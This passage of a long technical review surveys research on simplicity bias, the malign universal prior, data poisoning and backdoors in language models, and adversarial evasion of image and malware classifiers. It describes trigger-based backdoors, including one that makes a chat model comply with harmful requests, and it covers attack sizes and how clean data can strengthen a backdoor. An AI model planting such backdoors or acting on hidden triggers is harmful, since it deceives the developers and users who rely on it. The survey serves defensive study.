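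The agents also face a problem of self-reference. To simulate a user whose learner considers the agents' own program, they have to simulate themselves, and this simulation always runs behind the original. By the time it reached the moment when the learner reads their output, they would already have passed that moment themselves.

A reader replies that the agents don't need an exact simulation. An expert advising a government alongside nine others can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of the government. This reply handles the self-reference problem fairly well, since the agents could predict a user's situation by reasoning about it. It is less effective at showing that a practical learner would give the agents any weight. Nostalgebraist answers that an idealised model can get the large effects wrong as well as the details. For example, a model of airflow does so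 if it leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to a wing.

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a learner is vulnerable, even without the universal prior, if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it can reason well enough to work out what beings in other universes might do. The learner can infer that these beings exist without simulating them, much as people discuss the simulation hypothesis without running simulations. Some learners that favour fast programs would meet these conditions.

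Few existing learners come close to meeting the last condition. Christiano also doubts that the problem will matter much in realistic cases, because it arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, which designers have other reasons to avoid. How strongly the argument applies to practical learners therefore depends on how capable they are, and it gives no reason to think that an image classifier's simplicity bias contains adversaries.

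### Penalising computation time

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, which is why a hypothesis can simulate a universe at no extra cost. A **speed prior** adds the logarithm of the running time T to the description length:

$$P(H) \propto 2^{-(L(H)+\log_2 T)} = \frac{2^{-L(H)}}{T}$$

Suppose the agents' program needs 10⁶⁰ steps and a rough but useful predictor needs 10¹². The penalties are about 199 and 40 bits, so the agents lose 159 bits relative to the rough predictor. That would cancel the 150-bit lead in the first example if the rough predictor were as short as the true hypothesis and fitted the data equally well.

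However, the true hypothesis simulates a universe too. If the agents' program takes a million times as long to run as the true one, the penalty reduces its 150-bit lead by only 20 bits, to 130. The penalty therefore protects the learner mainly by favouring quick approximations over both. The drawback is that a learner with a speed prior may reject the correct laws of physics because they take too long to compute. One reader of Wyeth's post thinks this is acceptable because most of science is approximation anyway. Another replies that if hypotheses aren't meant to describe reality, it is harder to be sure that they have no aims of their own.

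A harsher penalty would exclude the agents more reliably. One of Xu's readers suggests a weight of 2^(−T), which counts every step as a full bit. But a program that lists the data needs roughly one bit of length and one step per observation, for a total penalty of about two bits per observation. Any rule that takes three or more steps per observation would eventually have less weight than the list, and the learner would memorise the data and predict nothing.

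Fast programs might also contain agents. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that the quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program that solves it. Making sure that this second program is also fast would lengthen the search, so even a strict limit on total time can allow an inefficient inner program, which might have aims of its own.

### Changing what the learner predicts

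Another proposal is to hide from the agents which version of the prior the learner uses. Xu describes choosing the programming language according to a very precise fact about history, which would take a lot of computation to simulate. Agents who can't predict the language can't concentrate on users whose version favours them, so they lose the 20 to 30 bits that doing so saved. But the learner's mistake bound depends on the length of the true hypothesis in the chosen language. A language chosen this way might make that hypothesis very long, so the user gives up some control over how many mistakes to expect.

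Kosoy prefers hypotheses that describe the world instead of the learner's stream of observations, so that the true one doesn't need extra bits to locate the source of those observations. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, works this way. Christiano accepts that this removes one of the agents' advantages but doubts that it is enough, since the agents can still concentrate on important decisions. The change also replaces a one-line definition of the prior with a much more elaborate theory.

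David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, suggests weighing hypotheses by what is at stake as well as their probability. Even if most people who face a decision are in short-lived simulations, the decision matters far more to those who aren't, so everybody should act as if they weren't in one. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance of soon seeing a message in the sky from the simulators, but would refuse a $100 bet on it, because the winnings would be nearly worthless in a simulation that was about to end.

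This removes most of the agents' influence over a learner that knows what its user cares about. But the learner no longer simply reports what it expects to observe, so it is less useful to someone who only wants a forecast. And if it has to learn from data what the user cares about, the agents can try to mislead it about that instead.

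## Whether more data defeats the attack

The answers described so far rest on different assumptions about what more data would do. If a learner can keep its preference for simple hypotheses and still eventually find the true rule, it only needs more data. If no amount of data corrects it, somebody has to change the preference or get evidence from elsewhere. In the bit-counting examples, more data stopped the learner from relying on a shortcut that was sometimes wrong, but not on one that was always right, and clean data had no effect on a trigger. Experiments with neural networks support much of this. But in one set, published in November 2026, adding clean data made a previously unsuccessful attack work, which the bit-counting didn't predict.

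### From the shortcut to the true rule, and past it

According to Marty and colleagues, a learner that minimises a two-part code can pass through three kinds of rule as its data grow. In the task of telling water birds from land birds, the simplest rule uses the background. A more complex, robust rule uses the bird. The most complex rule also identifies the environment a picture comes from, such as a particular collection of photographs, and adjusts its answer to the patterns in that environment. This rule fits the training data best, but it can fail in an environment the learner hasn't seen.

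Let L be a rule's description length and d the average number of bits it needs per label. Its total after N examples is L + Nd, which is a straight line in N. The learner switches rules where two lines cross:

$$N_{\min} = \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{d_{\text{shortcut}} - d_{\text{robust}}}, \qquad N_{\max} = \frac{L_{\text{environment}} - L_{\text{robust}}}{d_{\text{robust}} - d_{\text{environment}}}$$

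The learner uses the robust rule only when the amount of training data is between N_min and N_max. With less data it uses the shortcut, and with more it uses the rule tied to the environment, so limiting the training data can sometimes make a learner more reliable. If N_max is smaller than N_min, the learner never uses the robust rule.

Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was 5 or higher. To test the lower limit, they made the colour match the label 75 per cent of the time, while the digit's shape always matched it. To test the upper limit, they flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so that the shape matched the label only 85 per cent of the time, and made colour useless by itself. A column of pixels at the edge of each picture held one of 100 random patterns that identified which of two environments the picture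 came from. A network that memorised all the patterns could combine them with the colour to get every label right.

To estimate each rule's description length, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the networks had fully learned it. So "simple" here means learnable from few examples. They then trained new networks on datasets of many sizes and checked which feature each network relied on by randomising the features one at a time, as Shah and colleagues had done.

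The networks switched features close to the predicted dataset sizes, with a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. They stopped relying on the colour with less data when it was noisier. The switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts that the learner drops one feature entirely when it starts using another.

This is good evidence for the theory, but in a narrow setting. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the predictions relied on measurements of how fast the same kind of network learned each feature by itself. The evidence is also somewhat at odds with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks never stopped relying on a noisy linear feature. Those networks may have had too few examples to switch to better features, or the theory may fail when the better features are much harder to learn.

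### When an adversary sets the limits

The theory describes shortcuts that nobody chose to mislead the learner, but an adversary can use its two formulas to choose one that does. If the adversary makes the shortcut as accurate as the true rule, the denominator of N_min is zero, and no amount of data makes the learner switch to the true rule. The exception is a learner for which the true rule is already the shorter one. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data can help here, because it shortens the description of complex rules.

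An adversary can also lower N_max. False labels make the true rule less accurate, and a trigger gives the learner a way to explain them. The 60-bit trigger clause in the spam example works like the rule tied to the environment. If one message in 100,000 is poisoned and the clause saves about 6.6 bits on each poisoned message, the learner adopts the clause after about 900,000 messages, so collecting more data from this source completes the attack. If the adversary can send only five poisoned messages in total, the learner never adopts the clause, however much mail it collects.

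It therefore matters whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Studies of language models used to assume that an adversary controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption, attacking them would require impractical amounts of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words).

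Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

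The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents scattered through the training data but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

In the main comparison, the larger models also had more data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a protective effect of the extra clean data. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They varied the amount of data much more in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that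 contained a trigger. They then fitted a formula to the results, which predicts that 80 per cent success requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could describe the same results.

A nearly constant number of poisoned examples is also what the bit-counting predicts.

However, the researchers planted only simple behaviours during pretraining: writing gibberish and switching from English to German. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

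Clean data also had much more effect when it came after the poison. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate of the harmful-request attack close to zero. Examples that directly countered the poisoned behaviour worked faster. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo poisoned to answer in German, 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate below 30 per cent. A two-part code does not depend on the order of the data, so this protection comes from the training procedure, not from a preference for short hypotheses. The protection may be substantial in practice, because developers usually train models to be helpful and safe after pretraining on web text. But Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of that later training, and they describe earlier findings on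 whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive.

### Attacks that need a share of the data

An adversary who wants to make a model worse at everything does have to add more poisoned data as the clean data grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of language models' training tokens, without using a trigger, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. This rise was roughly proportional to a power of ε.

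They also prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the damage should generally grow as ε² when ε is small. A small move away from an optimum barely changes the objective, so the term proportional to ε disappears. Under this law, doubling the dataset with clean text would halve the poisoned share and cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they explain with a model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. With any positive exponent, the damage shrinks as clean data dilute the poison. This makes sense because clean text provides evidence against random corruption but no evidence about a trigger it never contains.

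The effect of planting opinions without a trigger also depends on the amount of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the researchers inserted comments favouring one of two rivals into public discussions in the training data. A model with 65 million parameters preferred that rival more often, by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the tokens. Later training to follow instructions left about 40 per cent of the effect in this model, but less than 15 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

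One attack with a trigger may also depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes giving a model a fondness for Catholicism that appears when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. The researchers conclude that the percentage of poison matters, because 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixes are 40% poison. But this doesn't settle the question, since 2,000 poisoned examples might already have been enough for the full effect.

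### Clean data that makes an attack work

In all these cases, adding clean data either weakens the attack or makes little difference. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which it strengthens the attack (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

In the clearest case, adding correctly labelled data made the attack more effective. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white square in the bottom right corner and the false label 7. They also included 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the square to test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned in training, the network labelled 9.8 per cent of them 7. This rose to 60.5 per cent when they repeated the training with 9,000 more pictures of 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without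 the square. The network labelled at most 0.3 per cent of the same test pictures 7 when the square was absent.

After training without the clean pictures of 0 to 4, the network also classified 83.5 per cent of digits from 0 to 4 with no square as 7s. It had largely learned that low digits are 7s, a rule that fits every poisoned picture without using the square. The 9,000 clean pictures contradict this rule, which leaves the square as the explanation for the false labels.

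In another experiment, the poisoned examples didn't visibly contain the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. An earlier study had found that such lists can pass on a trait to another copy of the same model, which is called subliminal learning. But a copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the combined set gave German answers to 72.0 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

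They found the same pattern in several settings. The figures are the percentages of responses that showed the behaviour when the trigger was present:

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| German replies, Qwen3-8B | 0 | 72.0 |
| German replies, Gemma-3-4b-it (another small model) | 0 | 98.7 |
| A 19th-century persona, from outdated bird names | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Harmful or hostile answers, from examples of gaming a test | 6.7 | 15.7 |
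| Unpoisoned digits read as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The persona figures are probably too high, because the language model that judged the responses was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 Gemma responses that the judge had counted as showing a persona, they found a coherent one in only 55.5 per cent. The rise from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent is smaller, but the total number of examples was held constant, so each clean example replaced a poisoned one.

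In the German experiment, too, replacing poisoned lists with clean ones could help the attack. With 30,000 lists in total, the German rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned, and it was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned. A second set of runs gave a lower peak at a slightly different share, so both figures are approximate.

### The controls and the failures

The extra training steps that usually come with adding clean examples probably do not explain the effect. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture gave no German replies, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4.0 per cent. In the digit experiment, every run had the same number of steps. The network saw each poisoned picture about 8 times in the largest mixture, compared with 38 times without the clean pictures, but it learned the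 backdoor better from the mixture.

The attack depended on the contrast between the examples. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt, the German rate fell to zero in all nine settings. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers also brought it to zero. For the digits, adding 9,000 more correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, instead of 0 to 4, lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent. But unrelated clean data could still help the attack. In the experiment with harmful answers, one set of general instructions raised the rate from 6.7 to 9.7 per cent.

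The effect has several limits:

- **Too few poisoned examples.** With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned to answer in German from about 500 poisoned ones, but not from 400. With only 500, adding still more clean lists weakened the effect once a training batch (the group of examples used for one step) contained fewer than one poisoned list on average.
- **The training method.** Plain gradient descent gave no German replies. The effect appeared with AdamW, a common method that adapts the step size for each weight. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, the model learned to answer in German, but in six of nine runs it later stopped.
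- **Poison that works by itself.** A model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers without any clean data. When the researchers put a trigger on the bad advice and added clean data, the model gave harmful answers mainly when the trigger was present. Gemma also learned the German backdoor without clean data when it had 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their language models were small, so the effect may not occur in the models that companies train from scratch.

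### How the learner divides the credit

Their explanation is a regression with two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Every poisoned example has both, so the behaviour could be due to either. The learner can also build up the behaviour from a contribution of each, b_task and b_trigger. Take the full strength of the behaviour to be 1. The learner then minimises

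$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trigger}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trigger}}^2$$

The first term measures how badly the learner fits the n_p poisoned examples. The constants a and c come from a penalty on large weights and act like extra examples in which the feature is present but the behaviour is absent. The constant a is much smaller than c because the task is a much larger part of the input than a single name, so a small weight on the task can produce the behaviour.

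Each of the n_c clean examples shows the task without the behaviour, so it counts against b_task. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.

Setting both derivatives to zero shows how the learner divides the behaviour. The part due to the trigger, the part due to the task and the part that it fails to learn are in the ratio

$$1 \;:\; \frac{c}{a + q\,n_c} \;:\; \frac{c}{n_p}$$

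The trigger's share of the total is Clarke and colleagues' formula:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary conversation can contain the trigger but not the number task, so L is also the share of the behaviour that appears there. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, and q = 1, the shares are:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Due to the trigger (L) | Due to the task | Not learned |
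|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | 97% | under 1% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% | under 1% | 75% |

A learner trained only on poisoned examples fits them almost perfectly but attributes the behaviour to the task, which is the simplest explanation. Asking it ordinary questions then reveals almost nothing, with or without the trigger. At this stage, a preference for small weights, one of the senses of simplicity, hides the trigger. Clean examples of the same task contradict the learner's explanation, and it then attributes the behaviour to the trigger instead. Clarke and colleagues compare this to gradient starvation.

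Measurements inside the German-speaking models fit this account. At one late layer, the instruction to answer in German shifted the original model's internal state by 736 units. In the copy trained on the mixture, the shift in that direction was 600 units when a prompt mentioned Michael and close to zero otherwise. In a copy trained only on poisoned lists, it was 100 units with the name and 51 without, although this copy never answered in German. These measurements cover only two copies.

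The formula leaves some results unexplained. It implies that poisoned examples alone are never enough, however many there are, but they were enough for Gemma. It also doesn't include batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data weakens the effect when there are few poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues treat it as a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

The formula suggests how their results could be consistent with those of Souly and colleagues. When clean examples of the same kind are plentiful, the last term in the denominator is close to zero and L is about 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. If a model is trained on billions of words of ordinary text, that text probably already provides enough contrast, so adding more changes little. The same is true of the spam filter, whose clean messages already include plenty of unmarked spam with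 the correct label.

This creates a problem for anyone who checks training data in separate batches. A suspicious batch may have no effect when a developer trains a model on it alone, but plant a backdoor when mixed with harmless data of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where examples came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this as a defence. Removing the names worked in their experiments, but they already knew the name was the trigger.

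## What happens when the preference is turned up or down

In the bit-counting examples, doubling the penalty on each bit of the hypothesis made a backdoor harder to plant, but it also made the learner slower to give up a shortcut. Neural networks have no setting for this penalty, so researchers change something related instead, such as the activation function, the penalty on large weights or the number of features. Each of these corresponds to a different sense of "simple", and several of the experiments involve no adversary, so results that seem to conflict are often about different things.

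### Activation functions that favour complex functions

An activation function is the curve that a neural network applies to each unit's output. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of the networks' simplicity bias to ReLU, so Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for curves better suited to particular tasks.

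Each curve consists of about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it can take almost any shape. The search has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network from random weights while the curve stays fixed. The outer loop then adjusts the curve to reduce the trained network's errors on held-out examples. Each round starts from new weights and a new split of the data, so the curve can't adapt to just one network and can later be used in ordinary training.

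Simplicity here means smoothness. In an experiment with no adversary, the researchers moved in a straight line from one training example to another with a different label and measured how much the network's output fluctuated along the way.

On four standard image collections, the learned curves hardly improved classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly rounded version close to GELU, a curve already in wide use. The learned curves helped more when the network had to output the class number for the same images as a quantity instead of choosing one of ten labels. With four hidden layers, accuracy on this task rose from 42.9 to 54.1 per cent on house numbers and from 16.1 to 22.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also increased with complexity on this task, but was unrelated to it on classification.

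Learned curves also helped on other tasks. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and the learned curves closed the gap. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve reached high accuracy about ten times sooner. A single curve learned on 22 such algorithmic tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

The likely reason image classification didn't gain is that similar-looking pictures nearly always have the same label, so the right function seldom has to change abruptly. But in a table, moving a date by one day can change the answer. Teney and colleagues add that researchers arrived at ReLU and similar activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks, so it is unsurprising that they suit those tasks. Not all of the gains come from weakening the preference, since networks with the same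 measured complexity but different activation functions still differed in accuracy on house numbers.

One of their tests resembles replacement, although nobody planted the shortcut to deceive. As in the earlier collage tests, each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which predicted the label, and an ordinary network used only the digit. A curve tuned for the photograph made the network use the photograph instead. But to tune that curve, the researchers needed held-out collages in which only the photograph matched the label. Diversity methods also need this kind of outside information. The researchers also had to stop training early, because the network went back to the digit if it trained for long enough.

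### Smoother and rougher versions of CLIP

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the strength of the bias in three versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. In two versions built on ResNets, they replaced the ReLU activation function with a smoother one, which can only strengthen the bias. In the third, a vision transformer, they rescaled the numbers passing between layers, which can strengthen or weaken it. They then trained each version further on CIFAR-10.

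They measured the bias by comparing how strongly a model reacts to coarse and to fine detail. In the smaller ResNet, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.39 with the stronger of the two settings in the table below. The figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly:

| Test | ResNet-50, original | Mildly smoothed | More strongly smoothed | Transformer, bias weakened | Original | Bias strengthened |
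|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new pictures of the same classes) | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.3 | – | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Nine kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur | 79.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 90.5 |
| FGSM (an adversarial perturbation found in one step) | 53.9 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 46.2 |
| PGD (an adversarial perturbation refined over many steps) | 41.2 | 28.1 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 21.7 | 17.3 |

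A stronger bias helped a little under **distribution shift**, when the test pictures came from a somewhat different source. ResNet-50 gained 2.1 points, or about 42 of the 2,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.1. The larger ResNet gained 0.7 points.

Results on wildlife photographs were less consistent. The score for photographs from new camera locations rose from 27.5 to 30.9 in the larger ResNet with mild smoothing but fell slightly in the smaller one. In the transformer, it rose by almost two points whether the researchers weakened or strengthened the bias, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Chang and colleagues judge by the average over old and new locations, and on that measure the transformer did best with a weaker bias.

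On corrupted images, mild smoothing improved both ResNets by about one and a half points, but stronger smoothing erased the gain. The transformer did worse with every change in either direction.

**Adversarial perturbations** had a much larger effect. PGD uses the network's own gradients to find the small change that most increases its error. Strengthening the bias cut ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD by 14.6 points, although its accuracy on untouched pictures rose slightly. The larger ResNet's accuracy fell from 33.9 to 22.7 per cent. Weakening the bias in the transformer raised its accuracy by nearly 11 points. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that an attacker can easily fool a network that relies on one simple feature. But Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels and uses only the network's output scores, showed no steady trend. Against it, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 17.8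 per cent with the mildest smoothing tested and fell to 3.6 per cent with the strongest.

Chang and colleagues also list attacks copied from one network to another among the cases where a stronger bias does better. This seems wrong, because they varied the bias only in the network the attacker used to prepare the perturbations. PGD perturbations from the most biased ResNet-50 lowered the target's accuracy to 53.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent for those from the original. The stronger bias therefore helped the attacker slightly, and the experiments don't show how it would affect a defender.

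Because all these adversaries act after training, the study is good evidence that a stronger bias makes a trained image model easier to fool, but it provides no evidence about poisoned training data.

### Frozen and learned features under a backdoor attack

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied poisoned training data directly. They compared a model that can only reweight the features it starts with to one that can learn a new feature. To get exact results, they used a single artificial neuron:

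$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{b}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The sign of f gives the label. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second term depends on how far the input lies along u in either direction, and b sets the strength of that dependence.

The clean data form two clouds of points, one for each label, with normally distributed noise. The adversary takes a share p of the examples in one class, shifts each by a distance α in a fixed direction, and switches its label. The shift is the trigger, and α measures how conspicuous it is.

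With frozen features, b is zero and only the linear part remains. This is a fair approximation to a neuron whose direction u stays at its random starting value, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the trigger and can't detect it. With learned features, u points in the direction that best detects the trigger.

The two laws follow from how far the poisoned examples move the score of a new input that carries the trigger:

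1. With frozen features, the poisoned examples tilt w against the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to pα. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so its score moves by an amount proportional to pα².
2. With learned features, training also gives b a negative value proportional to pα². The squared term for a triggered input is about α², so its score moves by an amount proportional to pα⁴.

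To keep the attack success rate the same as p shrinks, the adversary has to keep these amounts constant:

$$\text{frozen: } \alpha \propto p^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{learned: } \alpha \propto p^{-1/4}$$

If the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the trigger must become ten times as strong against frozen features but only about 3.2 times as strong against learned ones. For a task on which the clean classifier is 93 per cent accurate, and an adversary who wants 90 per cent success, their formulas for small p give these trigger strengths, in standard deviations of the data within a class:

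| Poisoned share of the class | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

In both cases, accuracy on clean data barely changes. The highest success rate a very strong trigger can reach is also the same, about 98.5 per cent in this example. Learning features only makes that rate easier to reach.

The learned direction doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. When one example in 10,000 is poisoned, an overlap of about 10 per cent is enough to make the squared term the easier route for the adversary. Seddik and Seddik also let training choose the direction, and the overlap was between 64 and 95 per cent.

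They present the result as an explanation for Souly and colleagues' finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough, however large the dataset, but it can explain only part of that finding. If the clean data grow a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, p falls a hundredfold and the model still requires a trigger 3.2 times as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger as the data grew.

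### The image experiments

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on data modelled on three image collections, using pairs of classes such as the digits 3 and 8. They estimated the average picture in each class and the way pictures vary around it, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from a normal distribution with those properties. The neuron therefore never saw an actual photograph. The measured slopes came out close to −1/2 and −1/4. With 1 per cent poison and the weakest trigger, the results were, in per cent:

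| Data modelled on | Learned: clean accuracy | Learned: attack success | Frozen: clean accuracy | Frozen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (3 or 8) | 97 | 97 | 85 | 15 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullover or coat) | 97 | 95 | 94 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (ship or bird) | 71 | 53 | 66 | 33 |
| Purely synthetic data | 93 | 8 | 93 | 8 |

The large difference in the MNIST row doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor, because the model with the squared term is a better classifier altogether. It is 12 points more accurate on clean data, where the theory predicts that the two models should be equal. On the synthetic data, where clean accuracy does match, the weakest trigger works about equally badly against both models. With 5 per cent poison, it succeeds slightly more often against frozen features (12 per cent) than against learned ones (10 per cent). The predicted gap appears there only with stronger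 triggers. At five times the strength and 1 per cent poison, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time against learned features and 33 per cent against frozen ones.

A test with an ordinary network is more directly relevant to practice. The researchers trained the same network in two ways, one that leaves its features almost unchanged and one that lets them adapt. On all four datasets and at every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough when the features could adapt.

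Whether freezing the features strengthens the simplicity preference depends on what "simple" means. If it means low capacity, freezing does strengthen the preference for the single neuron, because setting b to zero removes hypotheses from the class, including the one that detects the trigger. This result agrees with Manoj and Blum's argument that a backdoor needs memorization capacity. The case is weaker for a whole network, because a wide enough network with frozen random features can still fit almost any labelling.

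If "simple" means using few features, the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, since the learner that is better at finding a single simple feature is easier to backdoor. A network that learns its features can concentrate on one direction in the input, while a network with frozen features has to spread its answer over many arbitrary ones. The experiments support limiting what a learner can represent, but they don't show that a stronger preference for simplicity protects it in general. They also add to the doubt that the results of Cinà and colleagues, many of which came from classifiers with fixed features, apply to networks that learn their own.

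### Few features or many evenly weighted ones

Security researchers ran into a version of this problem in the 2010s, when spam and malware filters were mostly linear classifiers with thousands of possible features. Engineers routinely kept only the most informative features, which made the filters faster and less prone to overfitting but also let spammers know exactly which words to avoid.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, tested how the number of features affects spam filters, using Enron e-mails. They trained four kinds of classifier on the best 5 to 1,000 features and simulated spammers who tested messages against the filter and rewrote them, within set limits, until they got through. When spammers didn't adapt, there was usually a best number of features, beyond which adding more didn't help. That number tended to be higher when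 spammers did adapt, despite the added risk of overfitting. The shift in error was larger when spammers could use substitutes, such as "cash" for "money" or "claerance" for "clearance".

Two remedies keep some of the filter's simplicity. One merges all the variants of a word into a single feature, so that misspelling a word no longer helps spammers evade the filter. The other still penalises using many features, but trains the filter against a model of how spammers will respond. The preference for few features was harmful mainly because the learner did not account for spammers' reactions.

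*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) examines how a classifier distributes weight among its features. Suppose all features are yes-or-no and the sizes of the weights add up to 1. An adversary who changes K features can then move the score by at most the combined size of the K largest weights. If one feature carries all the weight, changing that feature moves the score by 1. If 100 features share the weight equally, changing 15 of them moves the score by at most 0.15.

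Demontis and colleagues capped every weight in Drebin, a detector of Android malware, so that the classifier had to use more features. With false alarms set at 1 per cent of harmless apps, an attacker who knew the classifier could reduce the standard version's detection rate to 60 per cent by changing two features. The same reduction in the capped version required changing fifteen. Without an attack, the capped version detected slightly less malware than the standard one. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between security and sparsity, meaning the use of few features.

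Security conflicts with only some kinds of simplicity. The rule "count how many of these 100 warning signs are present" has a fairly short description even though it uses 100 features. Its even weights are also simple in the sense of being small, since dividing a fixed total equally gives the lowest sum of squares. But the standard Drebin classifier already had a penalty on squared weights and still relied too heavily on a few features, so the penalty alone isn't enough to prevent this.

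The best distribution of weight also depends on what the adversary can change. If it can alter every feature, but each by at most ε, it can move the score by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|)$$

LASSO, the best-known method for choosing few features, penalises this sum of absolute weights. A penalty that encourages sparsity can therefore help against faint changes to every feature, as in altered photographs, while even weights help against large changes to a few features, as in malware. This difference may be why the question of whether sparsity helps has stayed open. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018), for instance, proposes LASSO as a defence against evasion. A compromise is to choose features for both accuracy and the number of changes needed to get past the classifier, as *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020)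 does.

### Poisoning the choice of features

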